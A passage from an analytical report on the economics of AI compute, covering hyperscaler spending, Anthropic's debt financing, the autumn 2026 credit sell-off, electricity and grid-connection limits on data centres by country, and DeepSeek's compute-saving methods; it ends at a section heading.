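Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings (capital expenditure) in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their forecasts for the full year and gets $720 billion to $740 billion, or roughly $2 billion a day. In January, the forecasts totaled about $640 billion.

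| Public programme | Approximate size | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, public compute, 2025 to 2030 | $2.7 billion | 32 hours |
| Canada, compute, five years from 2024 | $1.4 billion | 17 hours |
| India, national AI mission, five years from 2024 | $1.25 billion | 15 hours |
| South Korea, all AI spending proposed for 2026 | $7 billion | 3.5 days |

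The comparison is a little unfair to the governments, because only about 75 percent of the large technology companies' capital spending is for AI, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). Some of the spending also goes to data centres in other countries, including Britain. Public programmes mostly serve researchers and start-ups and do not aim to match Google. But even a tenfold increase in the British budget would cover only two weeks of the companies' spending.

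Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the hyperscalers' spending at $154 billion in 2023, slightly less than the year before, and at $777 billion in 2026. Even professional forecasters were slow to anticipate the increase. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI spending that year rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July. A finance ministry setting a five-year AI budget in 2024 therefore had little chance of estimating the scale correctly.

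### Why the money gathers in a few companies

The five hyperscalers owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They already had large incomes from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud services. Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in cash in the third quarter of 2026, about 16 times the British programme. These companies also have customers for any chips their own researchers don't need, which removes much of the risk in the GPT-4 example.

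When companies run short of cash, they can turn to the deepest capital markets in the world. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reported. Anthropic, which is not listed on a stock exchange, raised $65 billion in a single funding round, according to Semafor.

Much of this money comes from abroad. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, are well suited to buying such large stakes, and those of Singapore and Qatar both invested in Anthropic in 2025. A country can therefore have plenty of capital and little compute. Canada's largest pension funds manage more than C$2 trillion, which they can readily invest in foreign companies such as Microsoft. A C$15 billion scheme to attract their money to Canadian data centres never launched.

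Long leases to creditworthy tenants attract the remaining money. Meta's two projects in Louisiana and Texas are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta is putting in 20 percent and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Investors can supply the other 80 percent with some confidence because Meta is very likely to be able to pay the rent.

### How Anthropic borrowed against its future

Anthropic had no such record when it announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing. Its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, and none of the main loans required Anthropic to buy the equipment itself.

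The largest deal, for $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. Investors lend to a company that exists only for this deal. It buys the chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Broadcom doesn't lend the money itself, but it has a reason to back the debt because it gains from every TPU system installed.

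Investors charged 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion, most of the debt that Broadcom supports, and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that it does not support. The lower rate saves $660 million a year. Broadcom's support accounts for only part of that saving, because the lenders it covers are also repaid first.

A similar arrangement pays for the buildings. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them on Anthropic's behalf, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. Ottawa's planned guarantees for Canadian start-ups would work in much the same way, except that taxpayers would replace Google and Broadcom and would not earn a profit on the chips.

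### Does capital set the limit?

Until the autumn of 2026, the leading companies seemed to be limited more by chips and buildings than by money. They looked more like companies with money they could not spend than companies giving up sites and chip orders for lack of loans. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because it did not have enough servers. In October Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

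Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That was reasonable for Anthropic, whose revenue rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. The conclusion is much less informative about a company without that growth or without a rich supplier behind it. For a Canadian start-up, the obstacle to financing is doubt about its future income, and more savings in Canada would not remove that doubt.

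Capital mostly follows expected revenue, up to a point. This makes it different from chips or electricity as an input, and makes an early lead hard to overturn. A company with compute can win customers and use that revenue to persuade lenders to finance more compute, while a country whose companies started late has to persuade lenders with forecasts.

Lenders' opinions may soon matter more to the hyperscalers. Epoch AI found that the companies' capital spending was growing by about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow by only 23 percent, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That was about right, as Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in that quarter. Over the preceding 12 months, the four companies in Fitzgerald's count had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They remain profitable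 because accounting spreads the cost of a server over its life, but further increases in spending depend increasingly on outside financing. Brill (2026) argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine the pace of AI. Brill runs a bond business at the investment firm Invesco and may be inclined to that view, but the cash-flow figures are consistent with it.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

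Lenders' confidence then fell. On 5 November, two days after elections that gave the Democrats control of Congress and raised the prospect of limits on data centres, the Nasdaq 100 index of mainly technology shares lost $2.5 trillion. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that some banks that had been eager to fund AI deals a few weeks earlier were now reluctant to do more, even with guarantees from the best-known technology companies. Such guarantees had made most of Anthropic's borrowing possible, so Epoch AI's conclusion from August is now less secure. The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026) also described banks cutting back data-centre loans and asking for higher interest.

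Bond investors were already nervous about the amount of debt. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) reported that hyperscalers had borrowed $296 billion by early November, more than the $250 billion Goldman Sachs had forecast for all of 2026. On the day of the sell-off, good-quality AI bonds paid 1.48 percentage points more than US government debt, compared with 0.77 points for other companies' bonds.

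A hyperscaler can easily afford that difference. On a 1 GW site built entirely with borrowed money, an extra 0.71 percentage points would add about $270 million a year, or 3 percent of the yearly cost. A refusal to lend would matter far more, and it would affect smaller cloud companies and developers with unproven tenants before Microsoft. In that case, tighter credit would concentrate chip ownership further and would probably hurt the middle powers' own developers more than the American companies those countries hope to depend on less.

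It's too early to say how much building the sell-off will stop. The companies made their spending forecasts in October, before it happened. MarketWatch quotes a portfolio manager who expects delays but about the same number of data centres in the end. Bank of America expects AI borrowing in the credit markets to grow by 31 percent in 2027, with nearly all of the increase coming from private lenders. Spending cannot grow by 70 percent for long while borrowing grows by 31 percent and cash flow by 23 percent, unless the companies sell many more shares. In the forecasts Vanguard collected, the hyperscalers' spending reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays roughly level until 2030. At that level, a single $200 billion machine would cost about a sixth of their combined annual spending.

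The losses from a real collapse would spread widely. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, puts the debt issued for the American buildout at more than $680 billion by October, and reports that the Federal Reserve counts over $3 trillion more in leases and guarantees that do not appear as debt in the companies' accounts. Pension funds and insurers hold much of the debt, so savers could lose money on data centres that their own countries never got to use.

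Lenders in Asia have another reason for caution. El Financiero's *¿Se 'enfría' el negocio de la IA?* (2026) reported in late November that banks were delaying large data-centre loans because new American limits on AI chips might affect the borrowers' customers. A developer there can have land, power and a tenant but still fail to get a loan because the bank is unsure which chips the US government will let the tenant use.

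## Electricity limits where data centres can go, 2024 to 2026

Including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, and newer chips draw more. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025. It puts the site's AI capacity at just over 200 MW, or a little more than 2 kilowatts per chip. A 1 GW site could therefore run about 700,000 H100s or nearly 500,000 GB200s, and it would need the entire output of a typical nuclear power station. In a year at full load, it would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours.

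### Cheap power or an early connection

The site's electricity would cost about $440 million a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and about $1.3 billion at 15 cents. Both sums are much smaller than the yearly cost of the chips and buildings, which Epoch AI estimates at about $7.6 billion for a typical American site.

| Yearly cost of a 1 GW site | Power at 5 cents | Power at 15 cents |
| --- | --- | --- |
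| Electricity | $0.4 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Chips, servers and buildings | $7.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Staff, maintenance and taxes | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $8.3 billion | $9.2 billion |

Tripling the price of power raises the total cost by about a tenth. The increase is even smaller relative to what customers pay, since a new GB200 rents for around $10 an hour and uses roughly 10 to 30 cents of electricity in that time.

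In the worst case, the grid company connects a finished site full of chips a year late. The owner then loses a year's use of its equipment, worth $7.6 billion, as much as it would save in almost nine years by paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for power instead of 15. Developers usually take delivery of the chips last, so an owner who sees the delay coming can send them elsewhere and lose only the use of the building. That loss is about $1.8 billion a year, still twice the yearly saving from cheaper power.

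Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy built a financial model to compare such effects. It covers a hypothetical 100 MW site with GB200 chips in each of ten countries over 12 years, and includes construction, equipment, power, staff, taxes, revenue and the time until the site opens. They assume that a chip earns $10 an hour at first, is in use 70 percent of the time, loses rental value as it ages, and is replaced after four years. The headline results average two versions, one in which the owner burns gas on site until the grid connection arrives and one in which the owner waits for the grid. They estimate that an American site is worth about $10 billion over its life.

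| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
| --- | --- |
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Electricity at one and a half times the price | $221 million |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers, partly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| On-site turbines at twice the price | $168 million |
| A hot climate, which raises cooling costs | $60 million |

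The cost of delay in this table comes almost entirely from the assumption that future income is discounted at about 6 percent a year, which is roughly what large technology companies pay for capital after inflation. At that rate, delaying a $10 billion project by a year reduces its value to $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or $9.43 billion, a loss of $570 million. The model gives nearly the same figure, so it adds little about data centres beyond what the discount rate already implies. The result is probably too low for a developer in a close race, which also loses customers and research time while it waits. It is also too low for a start-up that pays 12 percent for capital, which would lose almost 11 percent of the project's value from a year's delay.

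Phillips-Robins and colleagues overstate the importance of time when they conclude that it "swamps every other factor". In their model, a year's delay costs only a quarter more than paying double for electricity. Losses rise linearly with the price of electricity, so tripling the price would cost about $880 million, as much as a 19-month delay. Opening a year earlier is therefore worth paying more for electricity, up to about two and a quarter times the American price. Within that range, they are right that a government would do more for investors by connecting a site sooner than by subsidising its electricity.

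### Which countries come out ahead

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranks first of the ten countries and the United States second. Finland, Canada and India follow, and Germany is last. The ranking could easily change. The United States would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer, and India would rise to second if its projects took a year less. A long war with Iran could push the UAE down to sixth.

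By the model's estimates, a project takes 22 months from approval to its first running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Speed clearly explains why Germany trails, but it explains only part of the UAE's lead over the United States. The UAE's site is worth 3.5 percent more than the American one, and opening two months sooner adds only about 1 percent, so taxes and other costs presumably account for the rest.

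The timelines are also uncertain. For the United States, the study started from 20 large projects in Epoch AI's data, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 with grid power. It then raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues have lengthened. The estimate for India's grid rests mainly on two projects by one company. The timelines count only the months after a developer has its land and permits, so countries where those take years look faster than they are. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their confidence outside the United States moderate to low, and the two-month gap between the UAE and the United States is well within the error.

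A more serious weakness is the assumption that a chip earns the same everywhere. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5 percent, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States. In the study's January 2026 check of cloud prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips, most countries were within 10 percent of one another, but South Korea's prices were 23 percent higher. If a South Korean site could keep charging that much, it would gain far more than it lost by opening 16 months after an American one. Prices that high probably reflect a shortage that new sites would relieve. Still, the presence of customers may affect a site's value more than anything a grid company does.

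### Britain's queue

In Britain, the main obstacle for developers is the wait for a grid connection. According to Envirotec's *Ofgem proposes grid connection fees to deter speculative data centre projects* (2026), the energy regulator Ofgem counted 315 data-centre projects in the transmission queue. Together they had requested about 73 GW, compared with Britain's peak demand of about 45 GW in 2025. *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026), by the industry trade body techUK, gives the same total but includes projects waiting to join local distribution networks.

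Developers will never build most of this. At American prices, 73 GW would cost about $2.8 trillion, more than three years of the hyperscalers' worldwide capital spending at its 2026 rate. The government wants only 6 GW by 2030. But grid planners can't easily tell which projects are real. A developer may apply for connections in several places and build in only one. If planners design the network for all of them, serious projects further back in the queue have to wait for lines that nobody needs.

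Ofgem reported in July 2026 that applications in the queue, from users of all kinds, had risen from 41 GW to 125 GW in under a year. Pinsent Masons' *Ofgem targets ‘speculative’ data centre projects* dates the rise to between November 2024 and June 2025. The government published its plan to attract AI data centres midway through that period, which may have encouraged some of the applications.

Under Ofgem's *Proposed data centre connection reforms*, a developer would have to provide security for a fee when it accepted a connection offer, and would lose the money if it dropped the project. It would also have to show progress on finance and planning or give up its place in the queue. Experience elsewhere suggests this could work. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre requests disappear once developers have to pay. If that happened in Britain,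 about 24 GW of requests would remain. That is four times the government's goal and more than half of peak demand, so Britain would still need to build a lot of grid.

Some British projects wait up to eight years for a connection, according to WiredGov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026). The Carnegie estimate of 34 months is consistent with this because it allows for on-site power and draws on projects that companies finished or at least announced. A developer facing an eight-year wait usually builds elsewhere and never appears in such data. At a 6 percent discount rate, waiting eight years instead of two at a rival site would reduce a project's value by about 30 percent.

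The AI Growth Zones offer discounted electricity and aim to connect sites to the grid up to five years sooner. For most projects, the earlier connection should be worth much more than the discount.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI's British project suggests that the price of electricity can still matter. In September 2025 the company announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and the cloud company Nscale. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026), the project was to start with 8,000 AI chips in north-east England and might grow to 31,000. In April 2026 OpenAI paused it without setting a date to resume. The company told Bloomberg that it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The regulation mainly concerned whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

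Energy costs were probably not the only reason for the pause. At about 2 kilowatts each, 8,000 chips would draw 16 MW. Even if British power cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour than power elsewhere, the difference would be about $14 million a year, while OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) connected the pause with a general cut in OpenAI's spending plans before it listed its shares, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties may also have contributed. Even a small difference in electricity costs can affect such a decision, because a company that is cutting its plans has to drop some sites, and those with expensive power are obvious candidates.

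Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to expand its London office. By the standards Britain used in 2018, this made the country more attractive to a leading AI company, because the researchers were coming even though the chips were not.

### Shortages in the United States

The United States has most of the world's AI chips, and its grid is struggling to power them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has called power the company's biggest problem. Epoch AI expects AI data centres worldwide to need more than 100 GW by 2030. If three-quarters of that demand were in the United States, as in 2025, AI data centres there would need about 75 GW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the country added only about 50 GW of round-the-clock generating capacity between 2000 and 2023.

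New power stations also have to wait to connect to the American grid. The average wait was five years in 2023, compared with less than two years in the early 2000s. Operators designed the approval process for a small number of large plants, but it now has to handle many smaller wind and solar farms. Construction of long-distance power lines has slowed as well, from about 2,000 miles a year between 2012 and 2016 to 700 miles a year between 2017 and 2021.

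A developer with permission to connect may still be unable to get the equipment. Transformers, which convert electricity between the high voltages of long-distance lines and the lower voltages customers use, are often made to order. Before the pandemic, buyers of large transformers in North America waited one year. They now wait more than two years on average, and sometimes five.

Many developers therefore generate power on site. The xAI data centre in Tennessee uses about 460 MW of gas turbines, and OpenAI's Abilene site received its first turbine permit within two weeks of applying. According to the energy research firm Cleanview, the developers of about 30 percent of planned American data centres expect to generate some of their own power. On-site generation shortens the wait for a typical data centre by a year, on the Carnegie estimates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without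 it, American timelines would be closer to German ones.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, is less sure that this will keep working. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which the IEA published in April 2026, cites satellite tracking showing that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects. Gas turbines are also scarce. Orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028.

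Data centres that generate their own power also need spare turbines. AI chips work in step, so a data centre's demand can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, and a site without a grid connection has no backup when a turbine stops. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generating capacity for a 1 GW site. It expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, which is much less than the 75 GW in the example above. On-site gas helped the companies that bought turbines early, but it will probably do less for those joining the queue for them now.

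Better use of the existing grid could help more. Grid companies build for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity most of the time. The IEA estimates that the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 GW of new data centres if these could cut their use of grid power for 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours. For a 1 GW site that costs $8.5 billion a year, switching off for that long would waste about $85 million of equipment time, though batteries could avoid part of the loss. A year's delay would cost about $5.5 billion if the Carnegie figure scales with size. A developer should therefore be willing to switch off occasionally in return for an earlier connection.

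Texas already applies a similar idea to power stations. Its grid operator lets them connect before it finishes strengthening the lines, and cuts their output when the lines are full. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country.

### Opposition from neighbours

Developers in the United States have moved fast partly by choosing friendly states, which is becoming harder. Polls show that data centres are unpopular. Legislators have proposed bills to block new ones in several states, including Virginia, long a centre of the industry, and Georgia and Oklahoma, which attracted developers with light regulation. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both left-wing members of Congress, have proposed a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues thought in June 2026 that it was unlikely to pass, but the November elections made investors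 worry more about restrictions, as the fall in technology shares showed.

People object to the noise, pollution and job losses they expect from AI, and above all to higher electricity bills. Whether a data centre raises its neighbours' bills depends on how much spare capacity the local grid has. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, which works out at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 100 MW data centre adds almost 0.9 TWh of sales. If existing plants and lines can supply it, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 9.2 cents and everyone pays less. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new plants and lines, the fixed cost rises to 11 cents, unless the regulator makes the data centre pay for the additions.

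The IEA makes the same point without giving numbers, and adds that data centres often reserve a larger connection than they use at first. The utility then builds for a customer that is not yet buying much power, and other customers may pay the difference. Opponents are therefore right about the crowded grids near existing data centres, where many developers want to build, but wrong about other places.

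Local opposition also causes delays. By the Carnegie estimate, a lawsuit that holds up a 100 MW site for a year costs the developer around $550 million, so the developer could offer a town a lot in return for its consent and still save money.

### How much electricity AI will need

In November 2026, the IEA projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). That is an average of 114 GW. The projection comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026) and is slightly above the 950 TWh the agency had projected in April. AI data centres account for most of the growth, and their use triples in five years in the April projection.

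This would still be only about 3 percent of the world's electricity. The world can generate enough, so the difficulty is local. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reported the IEA's warning that fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 GW, roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, the planned projects would need more power than the market's entire current peak demand.

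The projection partly reflects how quickly grids can expand, so it does not measure how much power AI companies want. The IEA said in April that shortages of grid connections, turbines and memory chips had made faster growth less likely, despite booming investment. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 GW, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are stuck in connection queues around the world. The agency thinks better technology and looser rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of them to connect fairly soon, but many of these projects, like Britain's, are probably speculative.

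By 2030, natural gas is expected to supply about 60 percent of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables about 70 percent for data centres in the European Union. A country's choice of energy source affects its emissions and how fast it can build, but has so far made little difference to its rank in AI.

### Countries with power and little compute

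China generates more electricity than any other country. In 2000 it generated a third as much as the United States, and by 2024 nearly two and a half times as much. Its officials can also override local objections and speed up permits. Yet in 2025 it had about 14 percent of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, while the United States had about three-quarters. The United States has more than ten times as much AI compute as China for each unit of electricity generated. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Another power station would therefore not increase China's AI compute, as it would in Virginia, where available chips are waiting for electricity.

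Electricity is therefore the limiting input mainly for countries that can get chips. China's electricity surplus would become a great advantage if its chip factories caught up or American export controls ended, because China could connect new sites much faster than the United States. Until then, the surplus helps by letting Chinese companies run slower chips that use more power for the same work.

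The Gulf states have energy, money and governments that can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, but their electricity systems are small. Together they generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total, so ten 1 GW sites would use about 11 percent of the Gulf's output. These states also have to buy their chips from American companies, and the US government can block the sales if it distrusts their ties with China.

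Canada's hypothetical 100 MW site does so well in the Carnegie model because the country has plenty of hydroelectric power and a cool climate. But a grid that can easily supply one such site may be unable to supply ten, and homes and factories already use most of Canada's clean power. The 1.2 GW site that Bell plans in Saskatchewan would use more than 10 TWh a year at full load, twelve times as much as the site in the model. Canada's existing AI capacity is well below what one would expect from its rank in the model.

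France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power and usually has some left to export. Its government has identified four sites beside power stations where a data centre could connect almost immediately, and has already dealt with land permits at 12 others. This reduces delays directly, and may well be a better policy than India's 20-year tax holiday, which could cost more than $500 million for a single 100 MW site. France's largest projects are still plans, though, and will at best match what American companies built years earlier.

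Finland has surplus wind power and lets developers apply for several permits at once, although some areas lack transmission lines. Its neighbours offer low energy taxes and quick approvals. Even so, all of Europe's major known AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

Norway has cheap hydroelectric power but no large company that trains models or sells computing to the world. Its case is perhaps the hardest to explain by a shortage of any input, because it also has good relations with Washington, a national investment fund twice the size of Saudi Arabia's, and few of the problems with regulation, finance or trust that Lokshin blamed. The fund can earn more easily by owning shares in American companies than by trying to create a Norwegian rival, and foreign companies that build data centres in Norway bring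 their own chips and customers.

A government that hosts other people's chips still has some influence, because it can tax the owner, inspect the site and set rules for the data. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a country or bloc with even a few percent of the world's AI compute to a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, because it could threaten to switch the machines off. But a host country has less leverage than an oil exporter, which owns its oil and can sell it later if it stops pumping. The host usually owns neither the chips nor the models, its data centres lose value every month they stand idle, and after one such threat the hyperscalers would build their next site elsewhere.

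## Whether better methods can replace chips, 2025 to 2026

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a language model called V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the models OpenAI and Anthropic were then selling, and its final training run cost about $5.6 million. Anthropic now spends that much on computing every 75 minutes. If a Chinese team could do this under American chip controls, other countries short of chips might also use better methods to make up for the shortage.

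### What $5.6 million paid for

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 in just under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, the version of the H100 with slower chip-to-chip connections that Nvidia made for China after the first US export controls. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
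| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The 2.788 million GPU hours reported for V3's training are believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. One H100 running at a third of its rated speed would need a little over 300 years to do that many, and 2.788 million hours is 318 years. GPT-4's training took about six times as many operations.

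The cost is correct too, but it excludes salaries, the price of the chips, and DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. Buying 2,048 chips at $30,000 each, including servers and networking, would cost about $60 million. Post-training looks almost free partly because V3 learned to reason from the outputs of another DeepSeek model, whose training is not in the table. DeepSeek also had more chips than it used for the final run. Lennart Heim, who studies compute at the research organisation RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that DeepSeek had reportedly acquired 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100s before the controls tightened.

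The $5.6 million is therefore roughly what another company would pay to repeat the run on rented chips if it already knew exactly what to do. A country without that knowledge also has to pay for the failed experiments.

DeepSeek then trained V3 further with reinforcement learning and released the resulting reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, describes R1's reasoning as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1. R1 was 3 points behind o1 on Epoch AI's capability score, a gap of about three months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. Epoch AI's compute estimates imply that the extra training would have cost about $1 million at the same prices.

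### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 5.5 percent of them for any one token. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all of each layer. In V3, most layers contain many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, plus any that all tokens share. This design, called a mixture of experts, cuts the arithmetic per token 18-fold compared with using every parameter. The saving for equal performance is smaller, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters would perform better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of only twofold.

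A router can also send too many tokens to a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them while other chips sit idle. During training, DeepSeek lowered each expert's score when it was overloaded and raised it when it was underused.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers. Eight bits can represent only 256 different values. When a large group of numbers shares one scale, a single unusually big number stretches the scale, and many small numbers round to zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale and added up partial results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

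The H800's slow connections needed a different solution. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens constantly travel between them, and moving the data took about as long as the calculations. A chip that did these in turn would calculate only about half the time. DeepSeek's engineers had each chip calculate on one batch of data while it exchanged another, and they limited each token to four servers. These changes removed most of the handicap that the American controls had imposed on the chip.

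Some of these ideas were already public, and DeepSeek's main contribution was excellent engineering. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google used a mixture of experts in 2020 and that the French company Mistral used one in its Mixtral model in January 2024.

### How fast methods improve

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Using results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, they fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and training token contributed more to performance every year. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

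At that rate, a model that costs $100 million in compute to train today would cost about $14 million in two years, even if chips became no cheaper. Across the whole range, it could cost from $2.5 million to $31 million.

DeepSeek did better than this trend. On trend, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen to a little under a fifth in the 21 months between GPT-4's release and V3's. V3 used about a sixth, but an update released in March 2025 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4. xAI's Grok 3, released two months after V3, used about 100 times as much training compute but scored only 2 points higher than the updated V3, which is within the margin of error. Estimates of American companies' compute are uncertain but very unlikely to be off by a factor of 100, so a developer with a great many chips can evidently gain little from most of them.

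Over the whole period, however, compute contributed more than methods. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models to larger training runs and 5 to 40 percent to better methods. If their trend held from 2014 to 2023, methods became 22,000 times as efficient while training compute grew about a millionfold, though nobody has directly observed an efficiency gain that large. Developers also adopted new methods and larger compute budgets at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

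### Methods that work best at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components each saved less than half the compute. Together, and counting the switch to the transformer from an older type of network called an LSTM, the changes cut compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for better data and other changes raised the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

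They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, and the transformer's advantage grew. It needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extended the two trends to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, about 10^22 operations:

| Change | Reduction in compute needed |
| --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
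| Dividing compute by the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

At 10^16 operations, by contrast, the whole set of improvements might yield only a 20-fold gain. Two laboratories can gain very different amounts from the same papers, depending on how many chips they have. The laboratory with fewer chips may also overlook a good method because it looks unimpressive in a small experiment.

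This is a serious problem for a university but much less of one for China. V3's training run was about 250 times as large as the 2023 budget in the table, easily large enough to benefit from the transformer. The 352-fold figure is also uncertain, because none of the transformers in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the result considerably.

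*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another reason for it. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. If chips had stayed scarce, researchers might have found methods that suit small budgets. DeepSeek's experience gives this some support, since slow connections between its chips forced its engineers to find workarounds.

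### Why better methods shorten the delay but not the gap

When frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 17 months behind. If methods also improve at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, and all developers share the improvements, the leader's progress is equivalent to a 13-fold increase in compute each year. The follower then reaches any given level of performance 11 months after the leader.

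The follower can therefore match last year's best model cheaply. But it cannot catch up by using methods that everyone shares, and DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too.

An 11-month delay matters a lot to a company selling models to programmers, who can switch to the best one, but much less to customers who don't need a frontier model. Heim pointed out that any given ability becomes cheaper to obtain over time, so chip restrictions can't easily keep it from another country for long.

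### How far China trails

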